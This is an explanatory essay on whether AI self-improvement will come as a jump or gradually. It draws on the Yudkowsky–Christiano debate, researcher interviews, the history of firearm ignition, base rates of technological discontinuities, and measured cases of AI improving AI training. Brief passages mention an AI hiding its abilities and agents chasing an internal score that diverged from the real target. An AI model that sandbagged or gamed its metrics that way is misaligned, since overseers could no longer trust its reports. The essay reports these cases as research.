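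Grace finds that chain reactions explain very little of the jump from conventional to nuclear weapons, since older explosives already worked by chemical chain reactions. The jump came from moving to a source of vastly more energy, with no source in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. She also considers whether people would have built a series of weaker nuclear weapons first if a critical mass had not been needed. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Even if the gain had been spread evenly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

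Her analysis means the bomb's history is not evidence that AI will arrive as abruptly as the bomb did, though the chain reaction can still illustrate feedback.

### When a faster method takes over

The rate of progress can change sharply without a leap or a threshold when a fast-improving method overtakes a slow one. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Alexander quotes, describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. In Go, programs that used tree search alone stopped improving well below the level of the best human players, and AlphaGo, which added neural networks, surpassed those players. A trend line through both methods may look smooth, but it continued only because someone found the second method.

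In AI research, the slow method is research by people, and the fast one might be research by AI. Suppose people's output starts at 100 units a year and grows by 10 per cent annually, while AI's output starts at 1 unit a year and doubles annually. The table begins in year 5.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Annual growth if only the better method counts | Annual growth if the two add up |
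|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 32 | 10% | 19% |
| 6 | 177 | 64 | 10% | 25% |
| 7 | 195 | 128 | 10% | 34% |
| 8 | 214 | 256 | 31% | 46% |
| 9 | 236 | 512 | 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 259 | 1,024 | 100% | 72% |

Each method stays on its own trend. If only the better one counts, growth stays at 10 per cent for seven years and reaches 100 per cent two years later. If their effects add up, growth is already well above 10 per cent in year 5 and rises a little more each year, so people can see the acceleration coming.

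Christiano expects something like the second case. He argues that whenever someone can build an impressive thing, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. By this argument, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. He does not deny that the result will be runaway growth, but he thinks AI will continue an acceleration that is already under way.

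Yudkowsky answered that the worse version could come five days before the better one as easily as five years before. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short in evolutionary terms. He also doubts that the worse version always exists in a useful form. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by quadrupling the wingspan of an earlier one that had failed.

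Alexander sides with Christiano here. He suggests that in many laboratories, interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the few problems they cannot, so some levels of ability suffice for two-thirds of research but not for all of it. Codex, an early AI programming tool, probably made AI research a little easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days. A sudden jump requires AI to help a little at first, then improve for a while without becoming more useful, and then suddenly do everything. Alexander saw no particular evidence for this specific pattern.

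Developments since then support Christiano's view. AI now writes most of the code while people direct the research, which is the intermediate stage he predicted. A sudden jump could still come late if the last few tasks to be automated turn out to be the bottleneck, because automating them would then allow a lot of progress at once.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how useful smooth trends are for prediction. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. People only work out afterwards which measure makes the two years look alike. Intermediate systems might also have little effect on the economy, because regulators could keep them off the market or an AI might hide its abilities. Christiano replied that if income and test scores were the wrong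 measures, Yudkowsky should propose better ones, and Christiano would predict gradual progress on those too.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as one example of a past jump. Christiano thought the jump happened because too few people had worked on Go to fill in the steps, and he expected fewer such cases once investment in AI reached hundreds of billions of dollars. This fits with his view of human evolution, which also attributes the jump to neglect. But his prediction depends on how thoroughly people search. A crowded field can still miss an idea, and technologies have occasionally jumped even when many people were working on them.

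### How AI researchers divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, which the paper defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

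Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 main questions about how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were. One question was whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion that would eventually sustain itself without people. Field and colleagues don't report how many participants gave each answer, but other results indicate participants' views.

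Only one or two of the 25 researchers rejected recursive self-improvement outright, and 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual route, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. But 16 transcripts contain doubts that growth would be explosive, for technical reasons such as limits on computing power or data.

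They disagreed more about whether a clear path to automated research already exists. Those at frontier companies mostly thought it did and that incremental improvements would be enough. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. This division differs from the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because the people who thought a leap was necessary tended to doubt that an explosion would come. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work by searching through design choices with enough computing power.

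Researchers inside the companies disagreed about thresholds too. One said AI has to reach a "bootstrapping level", such as being able to judge its own answers, after which human time would stop limiting progress. Another said the process seemed much more gradual, and rejected the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will start once somebody gets it working. A startup founder gave a modern version of the argument about lopsidedness. Models are much better at mathematics than at creative writing, for example, and he thought rapid acceleration would become more likely as their abilities evened out, because they would no longer get stuck on the things they do badly.

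When asked what evidence would change their minds, participants most often mentioned programming ability, and some mentioned mathematics competitions. Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled to find a forecast on which they differed, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until the jump. They finally bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Yudkowsky thought an early AI win slightly more likely than Christiano did. Field and colleagues report that an OpenAI model won a gold medal there in 2025. This is at most mild evidence for Yudkowsky, because it shows that progress in mathematics was fast, but not whether it was sudden.

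Interviewees disagreed about the reasons for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had watched progress overturn one sceptical argument after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join. The sample is too small and too dependent on personal contacts to show how common any of these views is. Field also identified the themes alone, and used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions into categories.

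## What does the succession of firearm ignition systems show?

Firearms are a useful case for debates about whether technology advances in jumps or small steps, because gunmakers changed how guns light their powder several times while leaving much of the rest alone. These changes ran from the early fifteenth century to the 1870s, and they can look like either a series of leaps or centuries of slow improvement.

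### From burning cord to cartridge

To load an early gun, a soldier poured gunpowder down the barrel and rammed a lead ball on top. A small hole near the barrel's closed end led to a pan on the outside, which held a pinch of finer powder. When the powder in the pan caught fire, the flash went through the hole and set off the main charge. The mechanism that lights the powder in the pan is called the lock. The first hand-held guns had no lock, so someone had to bring a burning cord to the powder by hand while trying to aim.

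The **matchlock** held the cord in a curved lever. Pulling the trigger lowered the glowing end into the pan, so the soldier could keep his attention on the target. Europe had a simple version of this lever by 1411, and the first dated drawing of the full mechanism is from 1475. Armies everywhere used matchlocks in the sixteenth century. Their weakness was that the cord had to stay lit for as long as the soldier might need to fire. Rain put it out, its glow and smell gave away his position at night, and it was dangerous near open gunpowder.

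The **wheellock**, invented around 1500, removed the cord and worked much like a cigarette lighter. The user wound a steel wheel against a spring. When he pulled the trigger, the wheel spun against pyrite and threw sparks into the pan. He could now carry a loaded gun under his coat and fire it with one hand. But the mechanism was complicated and needed a highly skilled gunsmith, so it went mainly to cavalry and officers, and ordinary infantry kept their matchlocks.

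The **flintlock** made sparks more cheaply. A spring drove a flint against a steel plate, and the sparks fell into the pan. Several kinds of flint-striking lock were already in use when Marin le Bourgeoys, a gunsmith at the French court, combined their best features shortly after 1610. Soldiers could reload his lock about twice as fast as a matchlock, and it misfired far less often. The Dutch army was issuing it by 1640, and in 1702 the Holy Roman Emperor ordered his forces to convert or scrap their remaining matchlocks. Damp could still spoil the powder in the flintlock's open pan, and the flint wore down.

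The **percussion lock** replaced sparks with a chemical that explodes when struck. The English chemist Edward Howard described one such chemical, mercury fulminate, in 1800. Alexander Forsyth, a Scottish minister who shot birds for sport, had found that the puff of smoke from his flintlock's pan warned the birds before the shot arrived. He patented a lock that used fulminates in 1807. By about 1820 other inventors had developed the percussion cap, a small copper cup containing a little of the explosive, though historians have not settled who deserves the credit. The soldier placed the cap on a hollow steel cone, the hammer struck it, and the flash went straight down the cone into the barrel.

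The **self-contained cartridge** put bullet, powder and cap together in one metal case. The soldier no longer had to handle the three separately, and he could load from the rear of the barrel.

| System | Source of fire | Invention | General military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchlock | Burning cord | 1411 to 1475 | Sixteenth century |
| Wheellock | Pyrite against a spinning wheel | About 1500 | Never general |
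| Flintlock | Flint against steel | About 1610 | 1640 to 1702 |
| Percussion cap | Explosive under a hammer | 1807 to about 1820 | 1839 to the 1850s |
| Metallic cartridge | Cap inside the cartridge | 1840s and 1850s | 1860s and 1870s |

The gaps between the inventions were roughly 90, 110, 200 and 40 years, counting from the earliest date in each row, so the pace did not quicken steadily.

### The trial of 1834

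In 1834 the Board of Ordnance, which supplied the British forces with weapons, tested six percussion muskets against six flintlocks at Woolwich. According to the Boise Gun Club, the flintlocks misfired 922 times, or once in every 6.5 attempts, and the percussion muskets 36 times, or once in every 166. These figures imply about 6,000 attempts with each kind of lock, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the difference.

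In *Flintlock vs. Percussion misfire rate*, a thread on an American Civil War forum, a contributor called trice quotes a history of the British army that gives the same result. Misfires fell from two in thirteen to almost none, and the percussion muskets were twenty-six times more reliable. The two accounts may come from a single record, so their agreement does not confirm the numbers independently. Another contributor, Don Dixon, reports that the Austrian army's flintlocks failed on the first try 15 to 20 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent of the time in rain. He gives no source, but the British rate of about 15 per cent is at the lower end of his dry-weather range.

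### Two arguments from the same history

One argument from this history is that small improvements do not produce new principles. A gunsmith could have gone on improving the matchlock forever, with better springs and slower-burning cord, without arriving at the percussion cap. By analogy, an AI system that makes small improvements to itself will end up with an excellent version of its present design, because a jump would require a new principle.

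The other argument is that even technological "revolutions" are slow, so self-improvement will probably be slow whether or not it involves new principles. Even if every lock embodied a new principle, it took more than four centuries to get from the matchlock to the metallic cartridge, and each new lock was used alongside the old one for decades.

Refining a design and replacing it differ less than the argument from new principles requires. Le Bourgeoys made his flintlock by combining parts that other gunsmiths had already developed, and it was the standard infantry weapon of Europe for well over a century. The percussion lock used a new principle but kept the flintlock's trigger, spring and falling hammer. *The Percussioning of U.S. Martial Longarms* (Schmidt, 1980) compares the last American flintlock musket, the Model 1840, with the percussion Model 1842 and finds that only the ignition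 changed.

A new principle can also bring little improvement until someone refines it. Austria adopted a percussion system that used small tubes of explosive instead of caps. By Dixon's figures, the early tubes failed 10 per cent of the time, only a third to a half less often than flintlocks in good weather. Baron von Augustin redesigned the tube several times, and in 1845 he changed the filling to half fulminate and half gunpowder, which cut failures to 0.5 per cent. Failures fell again, to between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, when the army moved to percussion caps in 1854. If these figures are right, changing the filling cut the failure rate twentyfold, while the new principle had at most halved it.

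That sequence also counts against the argument from time. Flintlocks had been the standard weapon for more than a century, and the twentyfold improvement came about ten years after Austria began using the tubes. An average over four centuries can hide such short periods of very fast progress.

### Reliability, rate of fire and effect in battle

As with the atomic bomb, whether the percussion lock counts as a jump depends on the measure. It cut misfires by a factor of 26, but a flintlock already fired on about 85 of every 100 attempts, so the percussion lock could raise the number of successful shots only to about 99. A line of soldiers loading at the same speed would therefore fire about 17 per cent more shots.

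| Measure | Flintlock | Percussion musket | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfires in the 1834 trial | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 166 | 26 times fewer |
| Successful shots per 100 attempts | 85 | 99 | 17 per cent more |
| Loading speed | Two or three shots a minute | About the same | Little or none |
| Range | Set by the barrel and ball | The same | None |

The gain was larger in heavy rain. If half of all flintlocks failed, as Dixon reports, and percussion muskets hardly ever did, the number of shots would double. The effect on loading speed is less certain. Some accounts describe caps as quicker because the soldier no longer had to fill the pan, but fumbling for a tiny cap may have slowed him down, according to the history that trice quotes. According to the same history, percussion did not increase range, which improved when armies found practical ways to load rifled barrels.

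The effect on casualties was probably modest as well. By one Victorian estimate, soldiers at the battle of Salamanca in 1812 fired 3.5 million cartridges and put no more than 8,000 men out of action, or about one hit for every 437 shots. Firing 17 per cent more shots with the same aim would have raised the total to around 9,400, while better accuracy could have raised it by much more.

Over a longer period, rate of fire gives a very different history from reliability. The *Class Book for The School of Musketry Hythe*, a British army textbook of 1861, credits an archer with twelve accurate arrows a minute and calls the longbow far faster and more precise than the musket. Minton, in an essay comparing firearms with AI, puts a musket at two or three rounds a minute, a rifle using standard cartridges at 10 to 15, and the Maxim machine gun of the 1880s at more than 600. The percussion lock made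 little difference to rate of fire. Guns were slower than the bow for centuries, caught up with it when cartridges arrived, and then became about fifty times faster with the Maxim.

Comparing the weapons by training time would again give a different result. The Hythe textbook describes archers as needing long practice, strength and skill, and English law required boys to start training young. An army that needed many soldiers quickly had good reason to prefer a slower-firing weapon that was easier to learn.

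Minton draws his analogy from the Maxim gun rather than from the locks. He suspects that AI is beginning to do to research, analysis and other knowledge work what the Maxim gun did to older ways of fighting. The comparison shows that a fiftyfold gain can follow a series of roughly fivefold ones, so the size of past steps does not limit the size of the next. It is not evidence that AI is at such a point now. Minton bases that suspicion on his impression of how far AI systems have improved over two years or more.

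### Chemistry from outside the gun trade

Percussion ignition depended on a discovery from outside gunmaking. Howard was a chemist, and Forsyth was a clergyman who was interested in chemistry and had a practical problem with his shotgun. Better tools and more gunsmiths would have led to finer flintlocks, but not to a percussion lock, which required an explosive that goes off when struck. This is the best support for the argument from new principles, because effort within a field may be unable to replace an idea or material from outside it.

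Once the chemistry was available, though, the invention followed quickly. Forsyth's patent came only seven years after Howard's paper, and Roads, in *Pattern 1838 Musket*, dates Forsyth's experiments at the Tower of London to 1805. The roughly two hundred years between le Bourgeoys's flintlock and the percussion lock are a poor measure of how hard the new lock was to design, because for most of that time inventors lacked an ingredient it needed.

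How far this applies to AI depends on what an AI researcher can work on. A system that can only adjust its own training settings resembles a gunsmith filing the parts of a lock. A system that can do research in general could also look for the missing ingredient, since it would have read about chemistry as well as gunmaking. It might propose a wholly new design, as human researchers did with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. But if the next large advance in AI depends on a new material or a new kind of chip, reading would not be enough, and the search would have to include slow physical experiments.

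### The delay between invention and adoption

Forsyth patented his lock in 1807, and the British army adopted percussion muskets for the ordinary infantry in 1839. His patent discouraged rival designs until it expired in 1821. But most British sporting guns used percussion by the 1820s, well before the army held its trial at Woolwich. A sportsman could buy a single new gun, whereas the army had to equip whole regiments and already owned many flintlocks.

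The army then moved to percussion in stages. According to Schmidt, regimental trials in 1836 compared three ways of altering old muskets with a new design by George Lovell. Six units, in places as far apart as Dublin, Gibraltar and Canada, each received four muskets of each type. All the altered muskets had faults. In 1838 the army authorised small numbers of new percussion weapons for the Rifle Brigade and the Foot Guards. The ordinary infantry were originally going to get flintlocks, to make up a shortage, but Lovell used a delay before the parts arrived to persuade the Board of Ordnance to choose percussion.

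Even then the change took years. Most of the British troops sent to China in 1840 still carried flintlocks. In 1842, 35 years after Forsyth's patent, Lord A. Lennox asked in Parliament whether 6,000 soldiers bound for India would receive percussion muskets, and Captain Boldero replied that the Ordnance could supply them (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 March 1842 vol 61 c604*).

The US cavalry had percussion carbines from 1833, and the two government armouries started making percussion muskets for the infantry in 1844. But the infantry fought the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848 with flintlocks, as Schmidt recounts, and a private contractor was still delivering new ones in 1848. The old guns were too good to throw away, so arsenal workers converted about 315,000 muskets to percussion. They closed the old hole in the barrel, drilled a new one on top, screwed in a cone for the cap and replaced the flint holder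 with a hammer.

Percussion ignition made the individual musket much more reliable at once, but the arsenal improved gradually because the army replaced its stock gradually. The American inventory for 1850–51 lists 160,000 new percussion muskets, 271,000 altered ones and 87,000 flintlocks. If these guns misfired at the rates in the British trial at Woolwich, the average for the whole stock was about 3 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent when nearly all of it was flint. A historian would therefore see steady improvement over several years in figures for the whole arsenal, but a leap in the Woolwich results.

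This delay is good evidence that large organisations replace equipment slowly, and it may indicate how AI will spread through the wider economy. It is much weaker evidence about a software loop inside an AI company, because the company doesn't have to replace a stock of equipment before it can use an improvement.

Armies can also own a weapon for years without understanding its consequences. Minton, drawing on a talk by the historian David Olusoga, describes how European powers used Maxim guns in their African conquests but did not expect the same slaughter when they fought one another in 1914. He predicts a similar delay with AI, in which professional qualifications keep their prestige for decades after they lose their economic value. If he is right, slow changes in attitudes and institutions would not be evidence that the technology itself was developing slowly.

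### Guns do not design guns

The most serious fault in the analogy is that firearms have no feedback loop. The quality of existing guns has almost no effect on how fast people invent new ones, so the power $p$ in Ord's equation for growth is close to zero. The history of firearms therefore cannot show what happens when $p$ is 1 or more.

Earlier ignition systems made later ones possible. The metallic cartridge contained a percussion cap, and the Maxim gun, which ran on recoil, needed standard cartridges so that the recoil would be nearly the same for every shot. Nearly all technologies build on earlier ones in this way. But people still did the inventing, at the speed people think, experiment and raise money.

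The Maxim gun has a different kind of loop, in which the recoil from each shot ejects the empty case, then loads and fires the next cartridge. This removed the soldier from the slowest part of the cycle and raised the rate of fire about fiftyfold, a fair example of what automation can do. But the rate then stayed the same, because firing did not improve the gun. In recursive self-improvement, each cycle would change the machine that carries out the next.

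The lack of feedback undermines the argument from time more than the argument from new principles. The centuries between locks reflect how fast human inventors worked and how long outside discoveries took, and AI researchers might change both. But they could still need new principles. If small improvements to one design eventually run out, a faster researcher will reach that point sooner and still have to find a different design.

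### How often technologies jump

Firearm ignition is only one example, and the histories of other technologies can suggest the opposite. It is better to start by asking how often jumps occur across many technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes this approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

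AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it raises some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. For example, one set of computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. The researchers have to judge which part of the record to treat as the trend and how to extend it, so two careful people can get different sizes from the same data.

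For a measure that usually grows by the same factor every year, the calculation is simple. If an advance lifts it to $J$ times the level on the trend, and the usual yearly factor is $g$, then

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}$$

A jump that would astonish people in a slow-growing field may barely count as one in a fast-growing field. If a measure grows by 2 per cent a year, a tenfold jump equals about 116 years of growth. It equals 5.7 years if the measure grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, as computing power per dollar has, and only 1.7 years if it grows fourfold a year, like the computing power used in the largest training runs.

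The percussion lock could count as a very large discontinuity or none at all, depending on the measure. Suppose, for illustration, that flintlock misfires had been halving every hundred years before 1834. A 26-fold reduction in misfires is about 4.7 halvings, so the discontinuity would be about 470 years. The discontinuity in range would be zero.

AI Impacts concludes that discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare on measures that are natural and that people want to improve. Its investigation was not yet complete, but it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. How common such jumps are also depends on the number of trends considered. Five jumps among fifty trends would mean that one technology in ten had a large jump at some point, while five among five thousand would mean only one in a thousand did. The count can also be off in either direction, because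 researchers looking for jumps will tend to examine the most dramatic technologies first, and they will miss any jump for which nobody kept records.

AI Impacts leaves out of the count any case in which a measure first rises above zero, because every measure that starts at zero has one. For example, the number of Xootr-brand scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. That was infinitely many years of progress by the definition, but nobody would call it a revolution. By the same rule, the first percussion gun does not count as a jump merely because there had been no percussion guns before.

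AI Impacts finds it unlikely that AI will start far above zero on something important, as critics could argue. An ability that transformed the economy should also show up on some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. Aeroplanes did start far above zero in width, at about 40 feet, but width is not what made them important. Still, AI Impacts accepts that researchers may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

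### Is AI an exception?

A low base rate is only a starting point, because AI may differ from most technologies in an important way. AI Impacts examines several proposed differences, and the percussion cap helps show what some of them would involve.

One proposal is that general intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so that finding it would bring most of the gain at once. The percussion cap, a copper cup with a dab of explosive in it, was a very simple invention that made firearms much more reliable. But large jumps have been rare, even though people have invented many simple things. To accept this argument, AI Impacts would need a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

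Another argument is that AI is easy to copy, so the first human-level system would soon become millions of systems. AI Impacts replies that nearly all products, especially software, take much more effort to develop than to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump more important, but it doesn't create one. This reply holds only if the slightly worse version was already in wide use, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about that.

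A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time it manages its weakest skill, it may be far better than people at the others, so several abilities could seem to arrive at once. A self-driving car, for instance, might be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough for general use. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but large jumps are uncommon even though such replacements are common. New technology can also usually work alongside the old before it takes over, as percussion weapons did in specialist units.

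Of the proposed differences, feedback bears most directly on self-improvement. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate events. It therefore considers the mere existence of a loop weak evidence for an explosion. It would change its assessment if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or if a model based on measured relationships between the variables predicted very fast growth.

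AI Impacts also observes that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step might be only a little faster than the last. The rarity of jumps in its survey is therefore a reason to doubt that one advance will suddenly carry AI decades ahead of its trend, but not that many small advances could come faster and faster. Because AI moves so fast, a jump that is small in years can also matter. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a jump equal to one year of progress would be a tenfold increase.

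AI Impacts found none of the arguments it had seen for a large jump convincing, but it considered the question open and noted that many thinkers disagree. It had not examined recent AI progress closely. It would have thought a large jump more likely if it had seen a substantial one on a measure that AI researchers were already trying to improve.

### Choosing the measure after the event

Critics of gradualist histories object that someone who knows the outcome can always find a measure that changed smoothly. On one estimate, a telegraph cable cut the time a signal took to cross the Atlantic by a factor of more than ten million on the day it began to work. A historian who wants to show continuity can plot another measure, such as the total volume of messages or the income from them. If any smooth curve is enough to show that progress was gradual, no event could count against the claim.

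The choice of starting point can also make the same history look gradual or sudden. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of the early eighteenth century was the first to succeed commercially, but it was practical only for pumping water out of mines. Engines good enough for locomotion came decades later. The development of steam power looks long and gradual to someone who starts with Newcomen, even longer to someone who starts with the steam-driven toys of antiquity, and sudden to someone who starts with the first useful locomotive.

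People who believe in jumps can also choose a measure that suits them, because any new product takes some measure from zero to one. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in deaths per raid, and percussion locks brought a sudden drop in misfires but no jump in range. AI Impacts reduces this problem by restricting its survey to natural measures that people wanted to improve, but doesn't remove it, because an army in 1830 wanted fewer misfires, faster loading, longer range and lower costs.

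A stricter test would name the measures before the event and report all of them afterwards, including those that did not change. For self-improvement, at least one has to measure time. If a series of AI systems went from human level to far beyond it in a week, a later historian could find that each was only a modest improvement on the one before. The series would look as gradual as the progress from matchlock to cartridge unless the historian also recorded how long each step took.

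## Are the improvements that AI makes to AI small or large?

The natural comparison for AI's contributions is the size of the improvements that human researchers made before it. Those improvements are easier to measure in AI than in gunmaking, because researchers can rebuild old designs cheaply. They can retrain a modern model without one of its innovations and measure how much more computing power it needs to perform as well.

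### How large were the human steps?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and swapped one component at a time for an older alternative. The components included the method that adjusts the model's weights during training and the way the model keeps track of word order. An innovation is worth a factor of 2 if the model without it needs twice as much compute to predict text equally well.

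Most innovations less than doubled efficiency. Their gains also overlapped, so a modern small model measured 7.9 times as efficient as a design from before the transformer, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Including published estimates for innovations that the team had not tested, such as better training data, still left the total gain under 100 times.

Much of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the size of the models. Before the transformer, a standard design for language models was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads words one at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy text-prediction target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at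 2017 training budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

Growing the model and its training data equally also became more valuable with scale. Influential advice from 2020 favoured putting most extra compute into larger models, until work in 2022 showed that equal growth was better. The table gives the estimated gains at 2023 budgets. Because gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

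| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 | 100% |

Most of the innovations were small, but one large one supplied most of the gain. This complicates the claim by Genewein and colleagues that most algorithmic gains come from many small changes.

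Even so, the transformer did not produce an enormous jump in a single year. A factor of 77 equals about four years of progress at the yearly rate Ho and colleagues estimated, well below the ten-year jumps AI Impacts found to be rare. This comparison somewhat understates the jump, because the transformer itself raised the average rate. The rest of the transformer's benefit came as companies trained larger models. A new principle can therefore look evolutionary on a chart of efficiency, because part of its gain appears only once more compute is used.

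Such a chart can show progress even after invention has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern design with more compute each year. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when the design is compared with an LSTM, but not at all when it is compared with an ordinary transformer.

The figure of 352 is uncertain, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total when the team varied the key slope by 25 per cent either way. But the study stops in 2023, before models that reason at length, and its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. The pattern may also differ in other fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 survey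 by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, which found mostly incremental and fairly smooth improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case in which an AI system improved the training of the models it ran on. To use AlphaEvolve, people choose a program and write automatic tests for it. Gemini language models then propose changes to the program, the tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

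In one project, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made a basic operation in Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The operation must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of training time, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

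Other results were of similar size. A new scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, which is a lot of hardware but a small proportional gain. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. Its most original result was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

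Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by the following year the company was using the system regularly in chip design. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing computer memory, when similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's, on which many specialists had already worked. All these figures come from Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses.

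### Programming and training with a fixed score

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report a much larger number in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

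Every model was given the same task, so the exercise shows rapid improvement in one skill. The factor of 52 is less meaningful because, as Favaro and Clark caution, it depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not measure how much faster real training would run.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to the daily work of an AI company: post-training a model with 30 billion parameters for a public contest in logic puzzles. In each round, eight agents began with the same training setup, which people had built and checked. Seven each tried a different kind of change, while the eighth ran the setup unaltered as a baseline for judging random variation in the scores. Another agent compared the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round. After four rounds over several weeks, the contest score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which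 placed the agents' model eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

In the third round, the agents' internal test score became a misleading measure of progress. It rose from 0.84 to 0.93, mainly because the agents had found a way to raise results on equation puzzles, but the contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In the next round, the system stopped trying to raise the internal score, which fell to 0.89, and the contest score rose to 0.86.

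Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as a discovery, because the system revised what it treated as evidence. But their fixed rules already told the managing agent to trust the contest score and to watch the gap between the two, so people had supplied part of the idea. The campaign is also a single run on one contest. The search instructions improved from round to round, but every round restarted from the original model, so the improved model did not help build the next one.

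MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has come closer to a working loop in which a model helps improve itself. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), its M2.7 model does 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work on its own development. It fixes code and adjusts settings, while researchers choose the goals and review the results. The model also improved the software it works through, which raised its scores by 30 per cent on evaluations that MiniMax designed, so outsiders cannot easily compare that gain with others.

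### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's scores and code, and worked for up to 48 hours.

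The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, with little loss of general ability. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

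Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contest was uneven. The agents could test and revise their methods, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the people submitted ideas without seeing any results. The comparison does show how much cheap repetition can achieve, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea brought no further improvement. The best runs also didn't depend on a wide search, because the variety of the agents' ideas declined slightly while their scores kept rising.

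An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. Favaro and Clark report that agents studying how a weak model can supervise a stronger one recovered 97 per cent of the possible improvement, while two people recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

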